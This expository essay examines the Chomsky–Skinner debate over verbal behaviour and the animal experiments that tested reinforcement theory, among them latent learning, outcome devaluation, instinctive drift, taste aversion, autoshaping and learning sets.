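Skinner held, for example, that when a person looks at a painting and says "Dutch", subtle properties of the painting control the response. Chomsky asked what Skinner would say if the person had said "Tilted", "Hanging too low", "Clashes with the wallpaper" or "Remember our camping trip last summer?" Skinner could only answer that some other property of the painting was in control. A painting has as many properties as we have ways to describe it, so this answer is always available. "We identify the stimulus when we hear the response," Chomsky wrote, so we cannot use the stimulus to predict the response.

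Words for absent things cause a related difficulty. Skinner described a proper noun as a response under the control of a specific person or thing. Chomsky replied that he had often said "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" without ever having been stimulated by either. Skinner used private stimuli, meaning events inside the speaker, to explain remarks such as "There was an elephant at the zoo". But Chomsky pointed out that, outside the nursery, people spend very little time naming what is in front of them. Most tacts would therefore depend on stimuli that nobody else can observe, as in Whitehead's scorpion example.

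MacCorquodale replied that Chomsky treated each controlling variable as if it acted alone, like the tap that makes a knee jerk. Skinner had insisted throughout the book that many variables act on an utterance at once, and MacCorquodale complained that the review never mentioned this. Along with the painting, the listener, the question just asked and the speaker's training in art all help make "Dutch" a more likely answer than "Tilted".

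MacCorquodale was right about what Skinner had said, and the point suggests some predictions, such as that "Dutch" should become more common if somebody asks which school the painter belonged to. But an utterance with several causes is harder to predict unless the theorist can say how much each one contributes, and Skinner had no workable way to measure this. In the laboratory, he measured the strength of a response by its rate during extinction. For speech he used several signs, including loudness, pitch, speed and repetition. According to Skinner, the owner of a prized painting will notice the speed and energy with which a visitor exclaims "Beautiful!" Chomsky replied that a long silence followed by a soft murmur may impress the owner just as much, although by these measures the response is very weak.

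Chomsky also admitted, in a note, that reinforcement can affect what people say. A 1958 survey by Leonard Krasner covered several dozen experiments, most of them with positive results. In some, the experimenter said "good" or "right" whenever a person used a plural noun, and the person went on to use more plural nouns, usually without realising it. Reinforcement made these people use one part of their grammar more often, but they had already learned what a plural is, so the experiments do not explain how they acquired that part of their grammar.

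### Is the law of effect a tautology?

Because Skinner defined reinforcers by their effect, his law that reinforcers strengthen acts is true by definition. Chomsky accepted the definition for research on schedules but thought it useless for everyday life unless someone could describe reinforcers other than by their effect.

Skinner's statements about reinforcement need not all be empty. By definition, reinforcement is enough to produce learning, but the claim that learning requires reinforcement could be false. MacCorquodale denied that Skinner had claimed this, but Chomsky had quoted Skinner writing that "Differential reinforcement shapes up all verbal forms", which is hard to read in any other way. Chomsky objected that Skinner used "reinforcement" so loosely that nothing could refute this claim either. In Skinner's examples, a child who imitates aeroplanes reinforces himself automatically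 by making the right noise, an artist is reinforced by the effect of his work on other people, and a writer may be reinforced by readers in later centuries. Chomsky thought "likes" or "hopes" would describe these cases just as well.

However, David Premack showed in 1959 how to identify a reinforcer in advance. He let young children choose freely between playing pinball and eating sweets, and recorded which each child did more. Children who preferred pinball then ate more sweets if eating earned them a turn on the machine, while those who preferred sweets played more pinball if playing earned them sweets. His rule was that a more probable activity will reinforce a less probable one. This makes the law of effect an empirical claim, because researchers can use the free-choice period to predict what will act as a reinforcer, then test the prediction.

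Skinner meant the claim literally. When Chomsky wrote that Skinner could not really mean that a "reinforcing" hobby makes the behaviour leading to it more probable, Skinner noted that he meant exactly that. Palmer gives the example of a man whose friends laugh at his joke. The man is unlikely to tell it to them again at once, which might look like a failure of reinforcement. Palmer replies that people have learned not to repeat jokes to the same audience, and that the laughter should make the man more likely to tell it to new listeners. This is a good answer if someone makes the prediction before observing the man with new listeners, but Chomsky's objection still applies if someone adds the qualification only after the man has failed to repeat the joke.

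Premack's method answers the charge of tautology in principle, but it does not justify all of Skinner's examples. Almost nobody has measured a particular speaker's free choices before explaining what she said. The example of the writer reinforced by future readers is harder to defend, because nothing that happens after her death can change how often she writes. Skinner would have to point to something in her lifetime, such as earlier praise, and then find out whether it had any effect.

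Chomsky also spent several pages arguing against the theory that a reward works only by reducing a drive such as hunger. He cited, among other evidence, an experiment in which monkeys learned to tell objects apart when their only reward was half a minute looking out of a window. MacCorquodale objected that Skinner had never held this theory and that other behaviourists had given it up. Chomsky had noted in passing that Skinner rejected it, and he later said that he had been aiming at behaviourism more generally. These pages do little to weaken Skinner's position, because he could count the view from a window as another reinforcer. Latent learning, in which rats appear to learn a maze without reward, may be a greater problem for him. Chomsky complained that Skinner could always call some part of the exploration reinforcing, but Skinner could not do this freely if he had to identify reinforcers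 in Premack's way.

### New sentences and the order of words

Adults reading a newspaper understand countless sentences they have never seen before, and they notice the misprints. Chomsky argued that these sentences are not similar to familiar ones in any simple physical sense. He wrote that attributing this ability to stimulus generalisation "simply perpetuates the mystery under a new title". Experimenters can place a new colour on a scale of wavelength, but nobody had a comparable scale for sentences.

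Skinner tried to explain what new sentences share with old ones by appealing to frames, and Chomsky gave several examples to show that frames were not enough. "Sheep provide wool" has no grammatical endings or small words to serve as a frame, yet no other order of its three words makes an English sentence. "Friendly young dogs seem harmless" and "furiously sleep ideas green colorless" have the same pattern of endings ("-ly", "-s", "-less"), but only the first is English. "Struggling artists can be a nuisance" and "marking papers can be a nuisance" also share a frame, but a speaker who knew only the frame could not tell that "can be" must be replaced by "are" in the first and "is" in the second.

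The example of the boy's hat has a similar problem. Skinner said that the "'s" is a response to the relation of possession. Chomsky pointed out that people also say "the boy's arrival" and "the boy's age", and a boy does not own his arrival as he owns a hat. If the child extends her frame to these phrases, something other than ownership must connect them. If "possession" just means whatever relation people express with "'s", the theorist has again identified the stimulus from the response.

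A defender of Skinner could reply that the frame was never meant to determine the verb by itself. Struggling artists are several people and marking papers is one activity, so the two situations may call for different verbs. This is a reasonable start and fits MacCorquodale's point about multiple causes. But it requires the speaker to respond to the number of things the sentence is about, not to the number of things present or the ending of the nearest noun. The theorist must then explain how the speaker identifies what the sentence is about, which is much of what a grammar describes.

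Chomsky found support in a 1951 paper on serial order by the psychologist Karl Lashley. Lashley described syntax as "a generalized pattern imposed on the specific acts as they occur", and argued against the view that a sentence is a string of responses in which each word sets off the next. In "The boys who lost the hat are coming", for example, the speaker says "are" because of "boys", five words earlier, and could put many more words in between. If each word depended only on the one before it, "hat" should lead to "is". Lashley concluded that the speaker must do some organising that observers can only infer from the finished sentence.

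This counts heavily against simple chains, such as a rat pulling a cord, seeing a light and pressing a lever. It is less decisive against *Verbal Behavior*, because autoclitics let a speaker's responses act on one another before the speaker produces the sentence. Skinner counted word order as an autoclitic, though Chomsky wondered what it could mean to call the order of some responses a response to them. Skinner included Lashley's organising process in his scheme but did not explain how it works.

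Chomsky proposed describing a grammar as a set of rules that generates the sentences of a language, much as axioms generate theorems. A speaker must apply some rules and can choose whether to apply others. Since children learn such complex grammars quickly and with broadly similar results, Chomsky suggested that humans are somehow specially designed to learn them. W. M. Wiest, who published the first systematic reply to Skinner's critics in 1967, answered that regularities in speech do not show that speakers have rules inside them. That is correct, but it does not help Skinner much, because a theory that predicts speech has to produce the same regularities whether or not the rules are in anyone's head.

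The review gives even less support to Chomsky's proposal than to Skinner's. Chomsky described his suggestion about the brain as speculation, and said that neither evidence nor argument yet supported any specific claim about how much of a child's language comes from feedback and how much from the child. He relied on what he called common observation, such as the immigrant child who picks up perfect speech from playmates while his parents struggle. This example gives good reason to doubt that careful shaping is necessary, but he had no records of what the playmates said or how they reacted to mistakes. Finding out how often adults correct children's grammar requires observing them.

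### Who has to prove what?

MacCorquodale agreed that Skinner's book was an untested hypothesis but said this did not make it wrong. He argued that Chomsky had no data to refute it, only the possibility that laws found in the laboratory do not hold elsewhere, "as if somehow nature maintains two sets of natural laws". He thought scientists should assume that a principle is general until it fails.

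In a 1973 footnote, Chomsky replied that MacCorquodale had misunderstood him. He said he had tried to show that Skinner's theses are plainly false if taken literally and uninteresting if taken loosely, not to disprove them with data. He wrote that MacCorquodale had only confirmed his point when he found harmless interpretations for Skinner's statements.

The footnote is fair about the loose readings, since it takes no experiment to show that a statement compatible with every possible remark about a painting predicts none of them. It is less convincing about the literal readings. The claim that speech needs no careful reinforcement is factual, and an idea is not refuted by sounding absurd when applied to conversation.

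MacCorquodale's appeal to uniform laws has a gap as well. Reinforcement might work the same way in conversation as in a lever box and still explain only a small part of what people say. Chomsky could accept that the same laws hold outside the laboratory and still argue that other processes matter more in speech, ones that experiments on lever-pressing rats would not reveal.

Palmer defends Skinner's extrapolation much as Skinner did with his cup of coffee, but uses Newton as the example. He says one could turn Chomsky's argument against Newton, whose laws of motion seem false if applied literally outside the laboratory and seem like craftsmen's rules of thumb if applied less literally. But Newton's followers could say which masses and distances to measure, whereas *Verbal Behavior* gives no comparable instructions for what to measure in a conversation.

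MacCorquodale and Chomsky also disagreed about whether a psychologist needs to know what goes on inside the speaker. Chomsky had written that one would naturally expect to need this knowledge to predict a complex organism's behaviour. MacCorquodale replied that people predict complex behaviour all the time without it. Chomsky did agree that, without independent evidence about the nervous system, everyone has to work from the record of inputs and behaviour, so the two were closer than this exchange suggests. But he thought the relation between inputs and behaviour was far more complicated than Skinner allowed. Predicting which new sentence a colleague will say next would bear on this, but predicting that she will say "good morning" does not, because a very simple theory could do it.

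Palmer calls himself a partisan and finds MacCorquodale's reply devastating, yet he concedes that Chomsky "raised a valid point" that the laboratory terms might not extend to speech, and that human behaviour might need additional or entirely different principles. Palmer describes the disagreement as a bet. Chomsky bet that speech differs in kind from the behaviour of other animals, and Skinner bet that it does not. On that description, Chomsky did not show that Skinner's view was false, but he did show that Skinner was wrong to write as if it were already established, since *Verbal Behavior* offers no way to identify the causes of an ordinary remark before someone makes it.

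### Why Chomsky's version prevailed

Skinner did not join the argument. He recalled that in 1958 he received 55 typed pages from someone he had never heard of, read half a dozen, decided the author had missed the point of his book, and went no further. According to Palmer, other early reviews of the book were mixed or positive, and all were respectful. For eight years, none of Skinner's supporters published a systematic reply to Chomsky's review. When it was reprinted in 1967, Chomsky wrote in a new preface that he knew of no attempt to answer it.

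MacCorquodale sent his reply to *Language*, the journal that had published the review, but its editors rejected it. Palmer could not find out why. The reply appeared instead in the *Journal of the Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, most of whose readers already agreed with him, and researchers in other fields have rarely cited it. *The Case Against B. F. Skinner 45 years Later* (Virués-Ortega, 2006) says that many rejoinders have had minimal impact and that Chomsky never answered them in detail. In the 1990s, however, Chomsky wrote four long letters about verbal behaviour to the behaviourist philosopher Ullin Place and agreed to their publication.

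Julie Andresen, a historian of linguistics, gave four reasons for the eclipse of Skinner's approach in *Skinner and Chomsky thirty years later*. They were a taste for cognitive explanations, the legacy of the 1960s, the appeal of a humanism that credits people with a fixed essence, and the way linguists understood their own discipline through its traditional texts. She thought all four had changed enough by the late 1980s for behaviourism to be better received. Her reasons mostly concern the climate of opinion, so they could explain why readers welcomed Chomsky's arguments whether or not they were sound.

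*How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* observes that textbooks often present the debate as if Chomsky won it, though it admits that Skinner overstated his case. The usual history goes further and credits Chomsky's review with ending behaviourism and making way for cognitive psychology. The dates do not fit this account very well. The review's first note lists committed behaviourists who had already expressed doubts about how far their results applied. In 1953 the psychologist Harry Harlow joked that the importance of the problems psychologists had studied over the past fifteen years was approaching "complete indifference".

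Skinner's branch of behaviourism was not very dominant to begin with. Chomsky remembered it as enormously prestigious in the 1950s, but Palmer thinks that was how it looked from Harvard. By Palmer's account, Skinner had perhaps a few dozen students and colleagues when *Verbal Behavior* came out, and they had so much trouble publishing in the main psychology journals that they founded their own.

Their work on language then grew. Palmer reports a count by John Eshleman in which research inspired by *Verbal Behavior* increased eightfold over the thirty years to about 2003. This is hard to reconcile with a collapse in 1959, but the figure comes from a personal communication and has no starting number, so the growth may have been from a handful of papers a year to a few dozen. The count also doesn't measure Skinner's share of psychology, which could have shrunk while the number of papers rose,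 since cognitive psychology was also expanding. *A Modern Collaborative Behavior Analytic Approach to Incidental Naming* reports that the book prompted far less basic research than Skinner's work with animals but became fundamental to methods of teaching language to young children with developmental delays.

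## Animal experiments that reinforcement alone did not predict

Some of the results that were hardest for reinforcement theories to explain came from rats and pigeons, the animals psychologists had used to develop those theories. Rats seemed to learn their way through a maze without any reward. They also worked less for a food that had become unattractive, even though working for it had never had a bad result. Other animals kept doing things that delayed or prevented their food.

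### Learning a maze without food

In 1929 Hugh Blodgett ran hungry rats through a maze once a day. Some found food at the end from the first day, and others only from the third or seventh. These later-fed rats improved little until they found food, and then their errors fell steeply. Blodgett concluded that they had already learned a good deal without showing it, and he called this latent learning.

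Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published a larger experiment in 1930, using a maze with 14 blind alleys. One group of rats always found food in the end box, another never did, and a late-fed group found it only from day 11. The late-fed rats improved somewhat before any food appeared. Their average then fell from about seven wrong turns on day 11 to about three on day 12, after a single meal in the maze, and from then on they did at least as well as the rats that had always had food. According to Ormrod (2008), in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, if learning requires reinforcement, the late-fed rats should have made no progress for ten days and then improved as gradually as the always-fed rats had at the start.

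Tolman took this to mean that reward affects what an animal does more than what it learns. A rat with no reward to run for has little reason to avoid blind alleys, even if it knows where they are.

The result was a problem for Clark Hull, who held that a reward strengthens the link between a stimulus and a response by reducing a drive such as hunger. Paul Meehl and Kenneth MacCorquodale worked out a defence of Hull's theory, which Philip Jensen, in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning* (1957), considered the best explanation the reinforcement theorists had. Their defence assumes that unfed rats already have a slightly stronger habit of taking the correct path than of entering a blind alley. Once a rat has eaten in the maze, the sight of the maze arouses its appetite, which increases its drive. In Hull's theory, the tendency to act is habit strength multiplied by drive,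 so more drive widens the gap between the two tendencies. If the habit strengths are 12 and 10 and drive rises from 1 to 4, the gap grows from 2 to 8, and errors drop at once.

Something other than food must have produced the initial difference, most likely the blind alley itself, which briefly traps the rat. Jensen reports that rats can learn to avoid blind alleys in as little as fifteen minutes, and that Reynolds, repeating Blodgett's experiment, found this improvement before the test runs began. Some of the learning was therefore not latent.

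Jensen suspected that rats simply tire of blind alleys, so he let some rats explore a maze for six hours before he put food in it. These rats later did better than rats that had not explored the maze, but exploring gave no detectable advantage when he walled off the blind alleys during exploration or used a network of loops with no dead ends. A rat with a general map of the maze should have benefited in the loops too. But Jensen's groups were small (the walled-off version used 21 rats in total), so he could easily have missed a modest benefit.

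Another weakness of Blodgett's design was that rats fed from the start differed from late-fed rats in hunger and handling as well as in when they found food. Other researchers let thirsty rats run past food and tested them later when they were hungry, but Jensen called the results highly contradictory.

Latent learning experiments are less decisive than their reputation suggests. Robert Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and listed, among their persistent errors, the claim that these experiments prove unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement. He also objected to the claim that Skinner thought reinforcement necessary, but this objection is harder to accept, because Skinner had written that only Pavlov's arrangement and his own change the probability of a response. The experiments do show that rats can learn a maze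 without food in it, and that their errors are a poor guide to how much they have learned. Hull had partly conceded this by 1952, when he held that the size of a reward affects how vigorously an animal uses a habit, not how strong the habit becomes.

Tolman also claimed that rats learn where things are, and he tested this against stimulus generalisation. In 1946 he and two colleagues taught rats a roundabout route to food, then blocked it and opened 18 alleys that fanned out from the start. According to Ormrod, generalisation predicts that the rats would choose an alley right beside the blocked one, since those were most like it. Few did, and the most popular alley pointed towards where the food had been. But a lamp had stood near the food, so the rats may just have headed for the light. Several later experiments also failed to reproduce the result.

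In 1948 Tolman wrote that a rat's brain forms something like a map of its surroundings. Many psychologists say the mind returned to psychology with that article, but Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that the map was a metaphor in a dispute among behaviourists, and points out that Tolman hardly mentioned it in the remaining twelve years of his career. MacCorquodale and Meehl complained in 1954 that Tolman's experiments challenged his rivals' theories but that he offered no clear theory to replace them, and a map does not predict behaviour without an explanation of how the rat uses it.

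### Spoiling the food after training

Tolman compared his opponents' view of the brain to a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing movements. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* explains that stimulus–response theorists thought experience strengthens the connection between a situation and a response. In their theory, food strengthens this connection but is not part of it. A trained rat therefore presses the lever because the lever is there and pressing has worked before, and it does not need to know what pressing will produce.

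Ormrod describes an early experiment by Elliott that seemed to show that rats do have such knowledge. Elliott's rats ran a maze for bran mash, which they liked, and on the tenth day he replaced it with sunflower seeds. The rats slowed until they ran more slowly than rats that had only ever had the seeds. But they had eaten the seeds at the end of the maze, so the poorer reward could have weakened their running directly.

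Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson ruled this out in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind free. They then took the lever away and made the rats ill with injections of lithium chloride, some after eating the pellets they had worked for and others after eating the free ones. When they returned the lever, it no longer delivered pellets. The rats that had developed an aversion to the earned pellets pressed less than the others.

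Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation. If training had only connected the lever to pressing, the two groups should have behaved alike at first. None of the rats had pressed since training, so nothing could have weakened that connection, and no press had ever produced a pellet the rat disliked. Both groups had been ill, and neither received food for pressing during the test. Someone who knew only how often each rat's presses had brought food would have predicted no difference. The rats must have remembered which food the lever produced and combined this with what they had since learned about that food.

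A defender of the switchboard view could reply that the lever reminded the rats of the pellets and so became unpleasant to approach. In 1985 Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla answered part of this objection by training rats to perform two different acts for two different foods. When they made one food less appealing, the rats favoured the act that had earned the other. In 1996 Dickinson and colleagues used a single pole that rats pushed left for one food and right for another. The rats again avoided the direction that had earned the less appealing food, and a dislike of the pole cannot explain which way they pushed it.

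But the switchboard describes some rats quite well. Adams reported in 1982 that spoiling the food reduced pressing in rats that had earned 100 pellets, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing for food they would no longer eat. Psychologists call an act a habit when it no longer depends on the present value of its result, a distinction that also separates two families of learning algorithm.

More practice does not always produce a habit. Rats on interval schedules, where food depends partly on time, form habits more readily than rats on ratio schedules, perhaps because faster pressing reliably earns more food only on a ratio schedule. Rats that earn two foods with two different actions often remain sensitive to the value of each food even after long training. The number of past rewards is therefore not enough to predict whether a rat will keep working for a food it no longer wants.

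The effect of long practice has proved even less reliable in people. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who had pressed buttons for snacks over three days kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it, whereas people trained for a single day cut back. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that they had tried five times to produce habits by giving people more practice and had failed each time. Eva Pool and colleagues published a study across several laboratories in 2022 that also found no general effect of longer training.

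People may still form habits despite these results. A few days in a laboratory may be too little practice, or people may work out what the experimenter is testing. Robert Hardwick and colleagues reported in 2019 that people who had practised a set of responses and then had to change them made habitual errors when they had to answer very quickly, but not when they had slightly longer. An ordinary devaluation test gives people plenty of time, so it could easily miss such a habit.

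### The Brelands' pigs and raccoons

Keller and Marian Breland studied under Skinner and then started a business that trained animals for shows, museums and advertisements. By 1961 they had trained over 6,000 animals of 38 species, most of them successfully. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) described some of the failures. Its title played on that of Skinner's first book, *The Behavior of Organisms*.

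One raccoon easily learned to pick up a coin for food. When it had to drop the coin into a metal box, it rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it out and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. When it had to deposit two coins, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse although it brought no food, and the Brelands gave up on their display of a raccoon with a piggy bank.

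Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a bank and at first did so briskly. Over weeks or months, one pig after another began to drop each coin, push it along with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. The Brelands thought the pigs might not be hungry enough, but making them hungrier made the problem worse. Eventually a pig might take ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, too slowly to earn enough food for the day.

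Other failures involved chickens. In one display, a hen pulled a loop to release a plastic capsule onto a slide, then pecked it off the end towards a customer. About a fifth of the hens started dragging capsules into the cage and pounding them on the floor. Hens that worked a miniature baseball game behaved well in their cage, but when the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs, the birds chased the ball all over the field. They had never been able to reach the ball, so they had no history of reward for chasing it.

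The Brelands noticed that each animal had drifted towards something its species does to get food. Pigs root, raccoons rub and rinse their prey, and chickens pound seed pods and insects. The Brelands called this instinctive drift and concluded that an inherited pattern will gradually displace a trained act that resembles it, even when this delays or prevents the reward.

The Brelands' reports are good evidence that trained behaviour can deteriorate despite continued reward. Skinner's principles gave no reason to expect a pig that has mastered a task to get worse at it while every completed set of coins still brings food, and a few such pigs are enough to refute the claim that reward will maintain any act an animal can perform. The reports are much weaker evidence about the cause. The Brelands chose their examples "more or less at random" from a large number of failures and had no comparison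 groups. For example, they did not give coins to pigs that had never received food for handling them, which would have shown whether the rooting depended on the link between coins and food. They also did not rule out accidental reinforcement, since the pigs' rooting did eventually lead to food.

They observed that the hens rarely seized capsules while a trainer was placing them by hand. Most of the trouble began when the capsules rolled down the slide, so movement might provoke the seizing. By then, however, the hens had also had more practice and more food, which might also explain the change.

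### Tastes and illness, lights and shocks

The Brelands accused psychologists of tacitly assuming that an animal can learn to connect any response with any stimulus about equally well. John Garcia and Robert Koelling published a controlled test of a similar assumption in 1966. Their rats drank sweetened water from a spout that set off a flash and a click whenever they licked it. Some rats then became ill from X-rays or lithium chloride, and others received an electric shock. Afterwards the experimenters tested the taste separately from the flash and click. The rats that had been ill avoided only the taste, and the rats that had been shocked avoided only the flash and click.

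Each half of the result is a control for the other. The illness experiment alone could be explained by rats noticing tastes more than lights, but then the taste should also have been the stronger cue when the consequence was a shock. The Rescorla–Wagner rule has the same difficulty, because if the taste is rated 0.5 for how noticeable it is and the flash 0.2, the taste will gain strength faster whatever the reinforcer. To reproduce the reversal, the theorist needs a separate learning rate for each pairing of cue and consequence, and has to measure it by experiment.

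Rats usually need to get food within seconds of pressing a lever to learn easily, so it was also surprising that, in later experiments, they avoided a taste even when illness came hours after it.

In 1982, Laurie Gemberling and Michael Domjan found much the same pattern in rats only one day old, using the texture of the floor in place of lights. Illness made the pups avoid a taste, and shock made them avoid a texture. Older rats might have learned from ordinary meals that tastes, unlike lights, are followed by feelings in the stomach, but these pups had had very little time to learn this. The cue that animals associate with illness also varies by species. In a 1971 experiment by Hardy Wilcoxon and colleagues, rats that became ill after drinking sour blue water later avoided sour water but not blue water, while quail, which find much of their food by sight, avoided both, and the blue more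 strongly.

Garcia and Koelling's rats were learning what to avoid rather than learning to work for food, so the experiment doesn't directly explain the pigs' behaviour. But its results make it hard to argue that one set of numbers, measured with lights and levers, will apply to whatever an animal learns.

### Pecking that nobody required

In 1968 Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins showed that pigeons can start pecking a lit disk, or key, without shaping. They lit the key for eight seconds and then gave the pigeon food, whatever the bird did. All 36 birds began to peck the key. Few birds did so when the food came before the light, so neither the food nor the light was enough alone. Brown and Jenkins called the procedure autoshaping.

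Reinforcement could not have produced the first peck, but it might explain the later ones. In the main version of the experiment, a peck brought the food immediately, and even without this rule food would soon follow any peck at the lit key. In 1969, David and Harriet Williams reversed the rule, so that a peck turned off the light and cancelled the food for that trial. A bird could get every meal by leaving the key alone, but the pigeons kept pecking and lost many of their meals.

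Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, pointed out that autoshaping follows the same procedure as Pavlov's experiments, with a light instead of a bell before the food. The bird comes to treat the light somewhat as it treats food. H. M. Jenkins and Bruce Moore supported this in 1973 when they filmed pigeons whose key signalled either food or water. Birds expecting grain struck the key with an open beak, as if seizing a seed, while birds expecting water pressed it with a nearly closed beak and made swallowing movements.

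The same explanation covers much of the misbehaviour the Brelands reported. The coins and capsules regularly came before food, so they became signals for it, and the animals began to treat them as food. The chickens that chased the ball had often seen it roll just before they ate. In 1982 William Timberlake and colleagues made the kind of comparison the Brelands had lacked. They rolled a ball bearing past rats just before giving them food. The food came whether or not the rats touched the ball bearing. The rats seized it, carried it about and gnawed it, but they did this much less when it did not signal food.

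But the signal does not quite replace the food. Staddon and Simmelhag found that substitution explained the Brelands' cases better than the law of effect did, but not completely satisfactorily. They noted that nothing in the study of salivating dogs would lead anyone to expect a peck aimed at the light. The form of the response also depends on the signal. When Timberlake and Douglas Grant used a live rat as the signal for food in 1975, the other rats approached and groomed it but did not try to eat it. To predict the response, one needs to know how the species behaves towards that kind of object when food is likely.

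Reinforcement still had some effect on the pecking. Federico Sanabria and colleagues found in 2006 that pigeons pecked less when pecks cancelled food than when pecks made no difference. The signal encouraged the birds to peck and the loss of food discouraged them, so a theory must include both influences to predict the rate correctly.

### Reinforcement as selection

Skinner had his own explanation for behaviour that was not required for reward. In 1948, he fed hungry pigeons every 15 seconds regardless of what they did, and nearly every bird developed a peculiar routine, which he called superstition. Skinner thought that each bird repeated whatever it happened to be doing when food arrived, which made it more likely to be doing the same thing when food next arrived.

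Staddon and Simmelhag repeated the experiment with closer observation. They gave four pigeons free food, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. Simmelhag watched the birds and recorded when each of sixteen activities occurred. In the first few seconds after food, the birds turned in circles, flapped their wings or paced along the wall, and these interim activities varied from bird to bird. As the next feeding approached, nearly all of them faced and pecked at the wall that held the food tray.

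If accidental reinforcement strengthened whatever a bird happened to be doing when food arrived, birds should have differed most in what they did just before food, the opposite of what happened. One bird's behaviour is particularly hard to explain in Skinner's way. After 26 sessions with irregular feedings, or more than 1,600 meals, it usually had its head in the tray when the food came, so chance pairings should have strengthened that behaviour. But when the feedings changed to every 12 seconds, it started pecking instead and continued through more than 90 further sessions with free food.

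Staddon and Simmelhag also made food depend on pecking a key, for two of these birds and for two others that had never had free food. The pattern of activities hardly changed. One of the birds that had previously had free food often pecked the key too lightly to operate it, as if it had carried over its old peck.

They proposed a two-part explanation modelled on Darwin's theory. Principles of variation describe which behaviour an animal produces in a given situation before reinforcement has had any effect on it. That behaviour depends on inheritance, earlier experience and what the situation signals. Principles of reinforcement describe how the less successful behaviour drops out. Reinforcement can favour one act over another, but only among the acts the animal produces, just as natural selection can work only with the variants that arise. A pigeon pecks when its box signals food, so reinforcement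 has little further effect.

This account fits the experiments better than the idea that food strengthens whatever comes before it. It is also consistent with shaping, in which the trainer repeatedly selects from the animal's current behaviour. Its weakness is that it relies mostly on the principles of variation, which are its least developed part. Unless someone can state them in advance for a given species and situation, one can explain any surprising act by saying that the animal was disposed to produce it. When Timberlake and Gary Lucas repeated the free-food experiment in 1985, their pigeons mostly stepped and turned near the tray and seldom pecked the wall. This still looks like inherited food-seeking and counts against Skinner's account, but no one would have predicted it from Staddon and Simmelhag's results.

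### What behaviourists gave up

Many behaviourists took the Brelands' paper as a defection. In a 2001 interview published by CattleDog Publishing, Marian Breland recalled that Skinner "took it that way himself at first", though he and the Brelands later made up. She said the couple had never meant to abandon operant conditioning and only wanted psychologists to look at other animals. Their company continued to use Skinner's methods, training animals for 47 years in all.

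Skinner had never denied that animals inherit behaviour. He had said that pigeons might inherit the peck, and in a 1966 essay on evolution and learning he treated the Brelands' cases as conflicts between what natural selection had favoured and what the trainer rewarded. This reasonably answers the charge that he ignored instinct, but it weakens his claim in *Verbal Behavior* that species had made little difference to the results, because the raccoon's failure depended on its species.

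Few psychologists now defend Hull's claim that all learning requires the reduction of a drive, or the assumption that any cue can become a signal for any consequence equally easily. Psychologists also no longer think that reward only connects a stimulus to a response, though this still describes some habits reasonably well. The law of effect survived in a more limited form. Consequences do change how often animals act, even in the Williamses' experiment, but the size of the change depends on the species, on what the surroundings signal and on what the animal knows about the food.

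Hull had hoped to calculate the exact probability of each response on each trial. According to *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, he and Spence worked with very simple arrangements because they assumed that the laws they found there would later explain complex behaviour. The results with pigs and pigeons were a setback for this plan because carrying a coin to a box and pecking a lit disk are among the simplest trained behaviours.

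## New behaviour produced in animals by reinforcement

The Brelands' pigs got worse at a task even though it kept earning them food. In other experiments, animals with the right reinforcement history did something useful that nobody had reinforced. These other experiments are the best laboratory evidence that reinforcement can explain new behaviour, though in several of them the experimenters had prepared much of that behaviour.

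### Learning sets

In 1949 the American psychologist Harry Harlow reported that monkeys could learn to solve a whole class of problems. A monkey faced a tray with two different objects on it, each covering a hollow. One of the objects always had food beneath it, whichever side of the tray it was on. After a number of trials Harlow started a new problem with a different pair of objects, and he continued for more than 300 problems.

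A monkey can only guess on the first trial of a problem, so the second trial shows how much it learned from a single choice. The monkeys did little better than chance on the second trial of the early problems, but by the end they were right on it more than nine times in ten. Harlow said they had formed a learning set.

The monkeys behaved as if they were following a rule: take the same object again if it had food under it, and otherwise take the other one. An animal that follows this rule is always right from the second trial on, even if its first guess was wrong. A monkey could not learn the rule from a single problem, because the rule has an advantage only across many problems. Within one problem, a simple habit, such as taking the red funnel, eventually earns food just as reliably.

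The simplest form of the Rescorla–Wagner rule has difficulty explaining Harlow's result. With a learning rate of 0.2, one rewarded choice adds 20 points of strength to a new object, whether in problem 1 or problem 300. Yet a single piece of food had far more effect on the monkeys' next choice in the later problems. A behaviourist can reply that the real cue was the monkey's memory of what it had just taken and whether it had found food. Reinforcement could then strengthen "take that one again" over hundreds of problems, like any other operant. This reply is reasonable, but it defines the cue and the response by their relation to the previous trial rather than by anything the monkey could see on the tray.

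Harlow also designed his problems so that one rule worked on all of them. Each problem had two objects, and the same one was correct on every trial. He thought his results explained what Köhler had called insight, since someone who saw only the last few problems, and not the long trial and error before them, would think the monkeys understood each one at once.

*Learning to learn* (2019) points out that psychologists had known of similar effects since the 1890s under names such as "transfer of training", and that Gregory Bateson had written about learning to learn seven years before Harlow. In the 1960s Bateson came across what looked like another example at an oceanarium in Hawaii.

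### Rewarding whatever is new

Trainers at Sea Life Park wanted to show audiences how they began to train a dolphin. At each of four daily shows they chose a new movement by a dolphin called Malia, blew a whistle as she made it and gave her a fish. Pryor and Chase (2014) report in *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior* that Malia surprised the trainers by producing new movements of her own. She coasted across the tank on her back with her tail in the air, and she swam upside down along the bottom, drawing lines in the silt with her fin. Bateson told the US Office of Naval Research about this, and a grant paid for the trainers to repeat the procedure with Hou, a young female with no experience of experiments.

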